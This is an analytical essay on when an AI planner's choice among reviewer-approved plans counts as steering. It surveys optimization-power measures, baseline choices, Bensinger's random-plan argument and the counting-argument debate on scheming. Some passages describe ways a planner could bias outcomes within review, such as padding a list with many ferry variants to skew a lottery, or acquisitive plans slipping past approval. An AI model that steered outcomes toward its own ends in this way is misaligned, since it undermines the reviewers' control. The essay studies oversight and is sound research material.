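# What Would Count as an Unsteered Choice Among Approved Plans?

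## Choosing among approved plans and what counts as steering

Several proposed designs for advanced AI use separate systems for planning and execution. A planner writes plans and chooses which one to propose. A reviewer, meaning the people in charge and any tools they use, approves or rejects that plan. An executor then carries out only what the reviewer approved. The appeal is that people can use a planner they don't fully trust, because the reviewer can reject any plan it proposes.

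Most tasks worth giving to a capable planner have many acceptable solutions, and the reviewer's standards leave the planner to choose among them. If the planner's choice serves its own ends, it has gained some influence over the world, even though the reviewer refused every unacceptable plan. Calling this steering means claiming that the choice made some outcome likelier than an unsteered choice among the same plans would have. It is surprisingly hard to say what that unsteered choice would be, even if the review is sound and every approved plan is acceptable.

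Eric Drexler, in an essay from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, called such arrangements open agencies. Generative models propose a range of plans, critics help people choose among them, and task-specific agents do the work under budgets and schedules. Drexler divides the system by role rather than by ability, so a very capable model could fill any role. In December 2022, David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, drafted a related but more formal design. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates modelling the world, planning against the model and acting, and has stakeholders review a policy before it is deployed. That draft is now largely out of date. Its successor is a programme at the British research agency ARIA. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, emphasises tools for formal verification.

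### What a yes leaves open

The approved set contains every possible plan for a task that meets the reviewer's criteria. If the set has one member, the planner can only find it or fail to find it. If the set has 1,000 members, the reviewer would approve any of them, so approval cannot determine which one goes ahead.

Picking one plan from 1,000 that a reviewer would approve takes about ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits. A reviewer who looks at one plan and approves it has given a single answer, and would have given the same answer to the other 999. In these designs, the planner does the rest of the selecting. The reviewer often has no idea how many plans they would have approved, since they see only the one the planner chose.

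Letting the reviewer compare plans helps somewhat. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of Drexler's position, competing models generate the alternatives and people choose among them with AI advice. Choosing among four submitted plans supplies two of the ten bits, and whoever wrote the plans supplied the other eight. If the planners share a bias, the plans they submit will share it too. Competition between planners reduces this problem to the extent that their biases differ, which Drexler expects of systems with adversarial roles.

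Favoring some outcome does not by itself make a planner's choice steering, because every way of choosing favors some outcomes, even a lottery. Suppose the people running the project drew the plan by lot to avoid steering. The draw would still settle which valley the lines run through, which contractor gets the work, and which town is connected first, all uncertain beforehand. Counting only important outcomes doesn't help, because any plan for something large is important to somebody.

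A choice among approved plans might count as steering when an outcome comes up disproportionately, meaning more often than it would have if the planner's ends had played no part. Judging this requires a reference distribution, or baseline, which gives the probability that an unsteered choice would pick each approved plan. Different baselines can lead to very different conclusions about the same choice.

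### A regional grid with 1,000 acceptable plans

In a hypothetical case, a planner designs the expansion of a regional power grid, and the reviewer would approve any of 1,000 plans. Twenty of these would leave the region dependent on one supplier for its equipment, which the reviewer either finds tolerable or has no criterion about. The 1,000 plans fall into five design families, and the 20 make up one of them. Human engineers working on comparable grids choose a design of that kind once in 1,000 cases. The planner picks one of the 20.

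Bits of selection measure how strongly the planner selected for dependence. They are the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which its choice raised the probability of dependence relative to the reference distribution. Each bit is a doubling of that probability. The planner's choice makes dependence certain, so the factor is one divided by the reference probability.

| Reference distribution | Chance of dependence on one supplier | Times likelier after the planner's choice | Bits of selection |
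|---|---|---|---|
| Each approved plan equally likely | 20 in 1,000 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Each design family equally likely | 1 in 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| The engineers' record | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The planner's choice had a one-in-five chance if each of the five families was equally likely, but going by the engineers' record, such a choice almost never happens. The planner and the plan are the same in every row.

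Watching the planner for longer would not close the 7.6-bit gap between the top and bottom scores, because the gap comes from a disagreement about the baseline. It is the base-2 logarithm of 200, the ratio between the two reference probabilities (one in five and one in 1,000). If the planner turned out to choose single-supplier designs only half the time, each score would fall by one bit and the gap would stay the same.

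Observing more choices does help rule out luck. A lottery over the 1,000 plans picks one of the 20 about once in 50 draws, and someone who saw only that draw might report 5.6 bits of selection where there was none. If the planner produced a single-supplier design for ten regions in a row, the odds would be about one in ten million even under the baseline in the table that makes such designs most likely. The cause would be systematic, but it might still be innocent. Perhaps single-supplier designs are cheaper to maintain and the reviewer would have wanted them for that reason, in which case the baseline should have favored them from the start.

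### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The use of logarithms here follows an older attempt to measure purposeful behavior in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes from the agent's point of view and a way to measure the size of the outcome space. If the space is finite, this can be done by counting the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one the agent achieved, including ties, and dividing by the total. The resulting share is the size of the target the agent hit, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the optimization power in bits. For example, achieving the second best of eight outcomes scores two bits, because two in eight is a quarter, or two halvings.

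*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this with an explicit default distribution in place of the count:

optimization power of x = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome ranked at least as high as x)

Two bits then means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four. If an action's results are uncertain, its optimization power is the average of this quantity over its possible results. The post says the default distribution could be what one would expect if nobody acted, or if the agent took some default action. When all outcomes have equal default probability, the formula reduces to counting outcomes. Yudkowsky's text already contained the more general idea, since it describes the quantity as improbability relative to a prior measure for the case without optimization.

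A comment under the 2023 post shows why counting outcomes is not enough. If the possible outcomes are "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and an enormous number of ways in which they might break, anything that leaves physics intact appears to have hit a tiny target. The remedy is to weight outcomes by what would have happened anyway, and the commenter recommended keeping careful track of which counterfactual one is using.

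The grid scores are a simple case of Yudkowsky's measure. If the 20 single-supplier plans are tied at the top of the ranking and the other 980 are tied below them, the default probability of doing at least as well as the planner is the default probability of choosing one of those 20. The three baselines therefore give 5.6, 2.3 and 10 bits, as before.

### Why the ranking has to come first

Inferring a planner's ranking from the plan it submitted makes even a random choice look optimized. Suppose the planner submitted plan 417, and someone infers that it ranked plan 417 highest. Since only one plan in 1,000 ranks that high, they conclude that the planner exerted ten bits of optimization. They would have reached the same figure for any other plan, because any particular plan is improbable when there are many.

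Yudkowsky raised the problem with coins. If thirty flips produce a string of heads and tails that had about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, how does one know that no mind wanted it? His answer uses message length: a claim about what a mind wants, and how good it is at getting it, ought to shorten the total description of what one observes. Claiming that a mind wanted this exact string doesn't shorten the description, because the claim has to spell out the string, which takes as many bits as the supposed wish explains.

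The same accounting applies to the grid. Suppose that before seeing any plan, the reviewer listed eight outcomes that a planner might have its own reasons to bring about, including dependence on a single supplier. Naming one of the eight takes three bits. Under equal weighting of plans, the hypothesis that the planner favors that dependence saves 5.6 bits in describing its choice, for a net gain of 2.6 bits. Measured against the engineers' record, the net gain is about seven bits. Under equal weighting of families, the hypothesis saves only 2.3 bits, which is less than the three bits needed to name the outcome, so there is no net gain from one grid. A second grid with the same result would raise the total saving to 4.6 bits and produce a net gain, because the reviewer has to name the outcome only once.

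So a list of goals written in advance constrains the inference, with a penalty that grows with the length of the list. Without a list, an analyst can always get a higher score by adding detail. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this the problem of granularity. Behavior that fits one goal usually also fits a more specific version of it, and there is no general way to tell which the agent is directed toward. The planner may have wanted a single supplier, or a single supplier with the northern corridor built first. If half of the 20 single-supplier plans build the northern corridor first, the second description scores one bit more. If all plans are weighted equally, an analyst who adds clauses until the description fits only the submitted plan raises the score from 5.6 bits to ten.

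Measures of goal-directedness in AI systems run into the same difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, warn that any such measure must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximizes some peculiar goal fitted to its own behavior. They let the goal refer only to variables other than the system's actions, such as the resulting states of the world. This rules out "the planner wanted to submit plan 417" but not "the planner wanted the grid that plan 417 produces", so for one choice among 1,000 plans it doesn't replace writing the list first.

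Even with the ranking fixed, a surprising result is not necessarily evidence of an optimizer. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. The commenter argued that we should instead compare how probable the actual result was with an optimizer and without one. If every optimizer that might have been present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result is evidence that there was no optimizer.

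*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) bases its measure on a comparison of this sort. It generates policies by methods that are more or less goal-directed. The least goal-directed method samples policies uniformly at random. A more goal-directed one samples a reward function at random and takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the more goal-directed method to its probability under the less goal-directed one.

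In the grid case, the ratio can vary widely while the surprise stays at 5.6 bits. If every planner with ends of its own would choose a single supplier, the planner's choice is 50 times more likely under steering than under equal weighting of plans, which is strong evidence of steering. If such planners have varied ends and only one in 50 would choose a single-supplier design, the choice is equally likely with or without steering, so it is no evidence either way. The ratio is the better guide to whether a planner has ends of its own, but it requires an estimate of what those ends might be as well as a reference distribution for the unsteered case.

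### The dispute over the default distribution

The longest argument under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is about what its measure captures. Garrett Baker objected that it describes the observer's beliefs. If a score depends on how improbable the result looked, then learning to predict an agent by understanding how it works should lower the score. Someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew what result it would reach would have to conclude that it was not an optimizer, and someone who knew everything would find no optimizers. Baker thought this definition was no better than defining "atom" by how well the hypothesis of atoms predicts the world, which would seem unsatisfactory.

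The reply was that the measure is deliberately relative to a prior. The score is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present, whether or not anyone believes this. Someone who learns about the agent will find its success less surprising, but the score doesn't depend on that person's full beliefs.

Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner gives the room a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so when the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. The score comes from the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, not from doubt about the robot, and it rises as the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. An experiment can address the complaint that counterfactuals exist only in the mind. One can set up the messy room with the robot, set it up again without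 the robot, and compare the results.

This seems a good answer to Baker's objection as he put it. A reviewer who learned that an equipment maker had funded the grid planner's training might fully expect a single-supplier plan, but the score would still be 5.6 bits, because it compares the planner's choice with an unsteered one, not with the reviewer's forecast.

It is a weaker answer to a second commenter, who agreed with Baker and went further. This commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that a uniform distribution over all possible states misses the difference. A different prior could capture it, but somebody then has to say how likely a taco is in each place by default, and the commenter called working out that default distribution "the entire problem".

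The default is easy to find for the tidying robot, because the room is still there when the robot is taken away. Without the planner, though, there is no plan, so an experimenter who wants a comparison has to choose a substitute: a random draw, a team of engineers, an older grid left as it is, the reviewer's own pick, or perhaps the same planner with some of its information removed. All of these are good experiments, but each could give a different result. The proposal to replace talk of counterfactuals with a controlled trial is sound, but whoever designs the control group still has to decide what counts as the default.

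Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes. The 2023 post considers whether a formula that also uses how much better one outcome is than another might avoid the default altogether. One attempt measured each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. This fails because adding a sufficiently terrible outcome, even one with no chance of happening, can make the scores arbitrarily low.

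Suppose the measure is an average over outcomes, rises whenever expected utility rises, and equals zero when expected utility is the same as under the default distribution. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an average that ranks all gambles exactly as expected utility does must be an average of utility itself, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. The measure must therefore be expected utility minus expected utility under the default, in some unit. It is no longer measured in bits, but it still depends on the default distribution, which sets its zero point.

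### Formal measures since 2024

More recent work defines optimization and power more carefully, mostly with a reference that the user supplies. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimizer as a function with three inputs: an amount of optimizing power, a target to maximize, and an initial probability distribution over states of the world. With no optimizing power, the output is the initial distribution. As power increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states where the target is close to its highest value.

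Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the initial probability of each state by e raised to the power k times the state's target value, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here k is the optimizing power. If a planner's target is worth one for the 20 single-supplier plans and zero for the others, and we see it choose from the 20 half the time, then k is about 3.9 starting from equal weighting of plans, 1.4 starting from equal weighting of families, and 6.9 starting from the engineers' record. The same frequency of choice therefore implies a weak optimizer or a strong one, depending on the starting point. As k grows without limit, the starting point stops affecting where the probability ends up, so Cross and colleagues' definition of a catastrophic target has to hold for every initial distribution. The starting point still affects how much of the change in probability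 to attribute to the optimizer.

Machine learning has a practical setting in which the reference distribution is already available. Best-of-n selection, a common way to improve a model's output, draws n candidates from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, cites a bound from Beirami and colleagues on how far this can move the output distribution away from the model's own. The divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about two bits for ten draws.

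Choosing among n draws can also add at most log₂ n bits of selection toward any particular outcome, because the chance that at least one draw has that outcome is at most n times the chance for a single draw. A grid planner that drew ten plans at random from the 1,000 and proposed its favorite could raise the chance of dependence from 2% to about 18%, which is 3.2 bits of selection. It would need 149 draws to make dependence 95% likely, or nearly 3,000 if it drew from a source that resembled the engineers' record.

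That is useful because an overseer can count draws without knowing the planner's goal. But the limit is relative to the model that writes the candidate plans. If that model already leans toward one supplier, a planner that draws one plan and submits it adds no selection, so counting draws doesn't measure the lean. The model's own output is available as a baseline, but it isn't necessarily neutral.

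*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent's performance from zero, for a policy that acts uniformly at random, to one, for full use of the agent's capabilities. A planner that always chose one of the 20 plans would score one toward the goal of dependence, whichever baseline marked the zero point, because it has gone all the way from the baseline to the maximum. The choice of baseline affects the score only for planners that go part of the way. This only partly avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, because the scale measures how fully a planner pursued a goal it was able to reach, not how far it moved the world in doing so.

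*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of a planner under review, in which an AI can only give advice and a person follows it some fraction of the time. It defines the adviser's power as the largest deviation it could cause from what the person would have done without it. Oberman wants this to be "a measure of steering, not luck", meaning that it should reflect an ability to change outcomes, regardless of how good the reachable outcomes already are. This power is what the adviser could do, whether or not it does it, while bits of selection describe a choice already made. A planner with great power in Oberman's sense may therefore have used none of it.

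Oberman measures deviation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The choice of measure matters as well as the baseline. On whether the region ends up dependent on one supplier, the grid planner's deviation is 0.98 from equal weighting of plans, 0.80 from equal weighting of families and 0.999 from the engineers' record. The first and last are nearly the same in total variation, which cannot exceed one, but they differ by more than four when deviation is measured in bits. Total variation is a sensible measure of how often things turn out differently, but a poor measure of how unusual a choice was.

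Even with the baseline settled, one number may not capture a planner's selection power, meaning how far its choice could shift the chance of an outcome. Oberman notes that the comparison is clear when one set of reachable futures contains another, but that ranking two sets when neither contains the other requires a further input, such as a utility function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives an example with many possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome does better in the first position, and an agent that cares only about achieving one does better in the second, so neither position confers more power for every possible goal. Similarly, there may be no ranking that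 holds for every goal between a planner that could keep one supplier out of the grid and a planner that could bring one in.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's capacity to steer outcomes is relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior commitments such as where the system's boundary lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be interpreted as having that goal unless some additional principle excludes the interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all.

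Abel and colleagues are surely right that a frame is needed, and the grid example is a small instance of this. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim and does not follow. Some reference points may still suit a given purpose better than others, and they list the selection of frames as an open problem. Oberman's baseline is hardly arbitrary. The worry there is that a person loses control to an adviser, so the obvious baseline is what the person would have done alone. The worry about the grid planner is that it chose who would supply the region according to its own ends rather than the reviewer's. A suitable baseline would be the choice it would have made without those ends, if that choice can be identified.

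## Treating every approved plan as equally likely

One way to define an unsteered choice is to give every approved plan the same chance, so the reference distribution assigns each of N approved plans a probability of 1/N. This follows the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities.

Treating every approved plan as equally likely looks neutral for good reasons. The reviewer would accept any of the plans, so weighting them unequally seems to bring in somebody's preferences. Equal weights also make no plan more suspicious than any other. The amplification ratio is the largest factor by which any plan's probability exceeds its probability under the reference distribution. If N approved plans have equal weights, a planner certain to choose one particular plan has a ratio of N, whichever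 plan it is. Any unequal weighting puts less than 1/N on some plan, and a planner certain to choose that plan would have a ratio above N. So someone who had to fix a baseline knowing nothing about the planner, and who wanted to minimize the largest possible ratio, would pick equal weights.

But all of this assumes a list of plans to count, and people can draw up the list in more than one way.

### Bertrand's chords

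The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic illustration in 1889. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line joining two points of the circle, is then drawn at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

Suppose we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, then turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second endpoint lands on the arc opposite that corner, which has a probability of 1/3.

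Suppose instead that we pick a radius, pick a point along it at random, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

Or we could pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the center. That region is a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

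One method spreads probability evenly over endpoints, another over distances from the center, and the third over midpoints. If somebody handed us a long chord, we would measure how strongly they had selected for length as 1.6, 1 or 2 bits respectively, and specifying "compared with a random chord" would not settle which figure to use.

### What counts as one plan

A finite set of approved plans has the same problem as the continuum of chords. We can count the plans, but only after deciding what counts as one plan.

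Say a town wants a way across a river, and the reviewer would approve a bridge, a tunnel or a ferry. With equal weights, each has a chance of one in three. But if a plan has to specify the bridge's color, and there are ten possible colors, there are twelve approved plans and the ferry's chance falls to one in twelve, though nothing about the river or the planner has changed. Someone else might count outcomes instead. Perhaps the town cares about whether trucks can cross at night, which the bridge and the tunnel allow and the ferry doesn't. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the ferry's chance is one in two.

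The problem is much worse with real plans. An author can reorder steps that don't depend on each other, rename a component, or add a comment, and each change makes a new text. If a lottery picks from a submitted list, whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result. A planner that wanted a ferry could submit one bridge plan, one tunnel plan and 98 ferry plans with different timetables, and a fair draw would then choose a ferry 98% of the time.

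The natural fix is to merge plans that differ only in ways nobody cares about. This works for plans that differ only in paint, but other cases are harder because deciding which differences matter is a value judgment, and equal weights were attractive mainly because they avoided such judgments. The reviewer's approval doesn't show which differences matter either, since the reviewer approved both the bridge and the ferry.

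### Weighting plans by length

In a formal language with no limit on length, the list of possible plans never ends. No distribution can give infinitely many texts the same positive probability, because the probabilities would add up to more than one. The usual remedy is to make longer texts less likely:

weight of plan p = 2^(−length of p in bits)

We then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Each extra bit halves a plan's weight.

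Length weighting can come from treating every text, rather than every plan, as equally likely. If a computer reads its program from a tape of fair coin flips, the chance that the tape begins with a particular 100-bit program is 2^(−100). Counting texts of a fixed size gives the same result. If every text is 1,000 bits long and a plan needs only 100 of them, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2^900 texts contain that plan. Only 2^890 texts contain a plan that needs 110 bits, so that plan gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

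The length depends on the language, though. Anyone can convert plans from one general-purpose language to another by putting an interpreter in front of them. If the interpreter takes c bits, each plan's shortest description grows by at most c bits, so its weight shrinks by at most a factor of 2^c. In this sense, the choice of language matters only up to a constant.

The constant c hardly matters to someone learning from a long stream of data, because the evidence keeps growing while the constant stays fixed. But a planner chooses from an approved set only once, and picking one plan from 1,000 takes only ten bits. An interpreter can easily run to thousands of bits, so a guarantee that two sets of weights agree to within a factor of 2^c allows almost any reordering of the plans.

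Suppose the shortest descriptions of the bridge, tunnel and ferry plans take 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 bits in one language. A second language has a built-in command for scheduling boats, which shortens the ferry description by 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. The other two descriptions stay the same length.

| How the weights are set | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry | Bits of selection if the planner picks the ferry |
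|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three crossings, equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Twelve plans, counting colors | 83% | 8% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Two outcomes for night traffic | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Length in the first language | 96.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Length in the second language | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0 |

Someone who chooses the language for encoding plans can give any plan at least half the total weight by assigning it the code 1 and putting a 0 in front of every other plan's code. Limiting the choice to languages already in use would prevent this, but ordinary languages differ by more than 20 bits in how briefly they express things.

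### Symmetry and explanation

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem did have an answer. The problem specifies neither the circle's size nor its position, so in 1973 Jaynes looked for a distribution of chords that stays the same when someone rotates, enlarges or shifts the circle. Only an even spread over distances from the center meets all three conditions, which makes the answer 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague also tossed straws onto a circle on the floor, and the chord lengths fitted this distribution.

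The argument works because moving the circle doesn't change the question. To apply it to plans, we need a change that doesn't affect the choice among them. Swapping the names of two plans would qualify if we knew only their names. But we know that a bridge costs more than a ferry and lasts longer, so swapping them changes the problem. The symmetry does hold among the ten colors, so red and green bridges should get equal weight. It doesn't determine how much weight bridges should get against ferries, which was the question. We could also require that splitting a plan into trivial variants not change the other plans' weights. That seems reasonable, but equal weighting of texts fails this requirement, and many other distributions meet it.

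Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), quote a narrower principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, though they don't accept it. Huemer would apply indifference only to variables that are explanatorily fundamental. If one variable explains another, the second's initial probabilities must be derived from the first's. The probabilities for a chord therefore depend on how it was produced. If a machine spins two pointers to set the endpoints, indifference applies to the pointers, and the answer is 1/3.

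A planner's training, its instructions, and any random numbers it draws explain which plan it submits. If we spread probability evenly over the random numbers, we get the planner's own output distribution, and no planner steers when measured against that. If we instead spread probability over the ways training might have gone, we get a distribution over planners, many of which may have ends of their own. Huemer's principle is a sensible guide to how a choice actually came about, but an unsteered choice didn't happen, so there is no process to examine until someone stipulates one.

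### Bensinger's random plan

If length weighting is a fair picture of an unsteered choice, such a choice may be deadly. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) imagines sampling a plan at random from all writable plans, weighted by length in some existing formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, meaning software that runs a working copy of a human brain. Bensinger thinks pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

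Bensinger grants that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority aren't, for three reasons. First, a task this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, whatever a plan's goal, it is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Third, people are both resources and threats, because a plan could use our bodies and the food, water and air we need, and we might build a rival system.

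The danger is thus supposed to come from the task, even if the planner doesn't hate people. This matters for the choice of baseline. Suppose that 99% of the baseline's probability is on lethal plans. A planner that is certain to pick a lethal plan has selected for lethality by only about 0.01 bits, while one that is certain to pick a harmless plan has selected for harmlessness by 6.6 bits. On this baseline, we would therefore want the planner to steer as hard as possible toward harmless plans, and a limit on the amplification ratio would make things worse. If no plan's probability could exceed twice its reference probability, harmless plans could have at most a 2% chance in total, however well-meaning the planner.

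Bensinger also claims that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. His point is that we ordinarily trust plans because they are weak or because humans wrote them.

Quintin Pope questioned this step in the comments on Bensinger's post. He argued that one can describe any process that generates plans as random sampling under some prior, so the description is uninformative until someone specifies the prior. He asked why a prior over texts in a formal language should describe what training does, and why it should describe training better than it describes human learning. Another commenter asked whether it was enough that training and human learning differ, since an arbitrary bias unlike ours would be unlikely to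 sample the plans we would. Pope wasn't convinced, arguing that people's learning biases also differ from one another and that training on human data gives networks somewhat humanlike biases.

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on where power-seeking comes from, makes a similar objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals an AI might have give it reason to do similar things, such as seeking power. Bensinger makes a claim about most of the plans that would succeed, and Turner calls this version success-conditioned convergence. Both claims need a probability distribution to define "most". Reality determines which plans would work and how much harder the safe ones are to find, but not which one a planner picks. Turner allows a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success tends to produce planners that choose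 dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence is strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. This bears only partly on Bensinger's argument, because Thorstad writes about what agents would seek, not which texts are short.

The best answer to Turner came from a commenter who gave the example of a sliding door between two containers of gas. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side. That is a good explanation of why you will fail to close the door with that many on one side, and it doesn't require studying the person closing it, though a device that tracked each particle could in principle succeed. The commenter didn't claim that AI plans are like this, only that pointing out the need for a distribution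 doesn't show that they aren't.

Giving every arrangement of gas particles equal weight yields correct predictions because collisions shuffle the particles. The comparison with plans is fair, but someone would still have to show that a search for a successful plan shuffles the possibilities in a comparable way.

Even if we accept length weighting, it is not clear that lethal plans dominate. One commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that a fully worked-out takeover might take longer to describe than a modest plan. A plan's weight, given that it succeeds, is proportional to 2^(−length) times its prior chance of success. Suppose a modest plan would work one time in ten, and adding a takeover raises that to nine in ten. The modest plan still has more weight if the takeover adds more than 3.2 bits to the description, since that outweighs the ninefold improvement. But if the modest plan would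 work only one time in a billion, the takeover can add almost 30 bits before the modest plan has more weight. Bensinger's argument is therefore stronger the less likely a modest plan is to succeed, so it depends heavily on the condition that the goal be superhumanly ambitious.

Another commenter agreed that such plans would be lethal but suspected the reasoning was circular, because the shortest successful plan is probably "run this program and do what it says", where the program is a dangerous AI. Bensinger replied that this adds a step without changing where the danger comes from. Bensinger added that thinking about plans rather than programs makes clear why an AI that only recommends plans isn't automatically safe, since a deadly sequence of actions is still deadly when people carry it out.

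Bensinger argued that a system able to imitate humans at this level would probably not be a human plus some noise. A commenter replied that we would ask such a system to predict how a human would do the task, rather than do the task itself, and then follow the predicted plan. The plans that a good predictor attributes to people are a very different set from all the plans that work, so they needn't be dangerous even if plans in the larger set are. This seems right as far as it goes, and it would mean replacing length weighting with another baseline.

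### What remains after review

Bensinger's plan is drawn at random from all plans that succeed, while a planner under review chooses only from successful plans that people would also approve. If the review is sound, the approved set excludes plans that kill everyone, which are the majority of those that succeed.

When nearly all the plans in the pool are dangerous, an approved plan is probably harmless only if the reviewer's error rate is below the share of harmless plans. Suppose that only one successful plan in a million is harmless, and that the reviewer approves every harmless plan and catches 999 in every 1,000 lethal ones. Out of a million random successful plans, the reviewer would approve one harmless plan and about 1,000 lethal ones.

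Even a perfect review leaves a milder version of the problem. Gathering extra resources or weakening possible opponents can make a plan more likely to succeed, even when the plan stays well short of anything the reviewer would refuse. Most approved plans for an ambitious project may therefore take about as much as the reviewer allows. If 900 of 1,000 do, then under equal weights, picking one of them counts as 0.15 bits of selection for acquisitiveness, while picking one of the 100 restrained plans counts as 3.3 bits of selection for restraint. Yet the reviewer might well have preferred the restrained plan if they had seen both.

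Turner notes that a planner under a correct safety constraint won't produce dangerous plans but will succeed less often, and calls this drop in success the alignment tax. Under strict review, the approved set may be tiny or empty for goals as ambitious as Bensinger's. For a river crossing or a regional power grid, the random-plan argument gives little reason to expect danger, because modest plans for such things often work.

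### The dispute over counting arguments

Belrose and Pope object to inferring that something is likely because there are many possible versions of it. Their main target is an argument from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other ends later. According to the argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since pretending to be well behaved would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

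They answer with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes its training examples can do anything on other inputs. There are far more networks of the second kind, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers, which have 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit the training problems, the share that gets even half the others right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, yet the network learned to add. Networks can also represent bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that classified their training examples almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones.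 Many of these were close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid. Coins and dice seem to support it only because people make them to be fair. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens reasoning from the principle to creationists' arguments that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have evolved.

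The addition example also shows how equal weights can mislead as a baseline. Naming one function among all those that fit the training problems takes about 1.4 billion bits. Under equal weights, a network that adds correctly therefore scores about 1.4 billion bits, even though it has no goal except, perhaps, to add correctly. A large score against equal weights shows that a process has structure, but any competent planner has a lot of structure, including one with no goals beyond the task.

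Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, replied that the parody should count the programs or network settings that implement functions, not the functions themselves. A network with one megabyte of memory could use half of it to store a table of answers, which leaves four million bits free to vary. If it stores a short program for addition instead, nearly all eight million bits are free, so there are vastly more ways to do that. This count favors networks that generalize, and networks do generalize in practice. One critic objected that this brings in a preference for short programs and so is no longer indifference. Hubinger answered that it is indifference about each bit. Both descriptions are accurate, which makes it hard to call either count neutral.

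Carlsmith's reply was less technical. He had relied more on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some further argument against it. Suppose you know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. If you then learn that he plays golf in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses, you have found one case where counting misled you, but you have learned little about his dinner. Evidence that training disfavors schemers would be relevant, and Carlsmith would rather discuss it directly. He also asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference when there are 1,000 suspects and no clues.

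Carlsmith seems to be right that counts can guide someone who knows nothing else. But a guess about where Bob ate is a forecast, and a baseline for steering has to describe where he would have eaten if his tastes had played no part.

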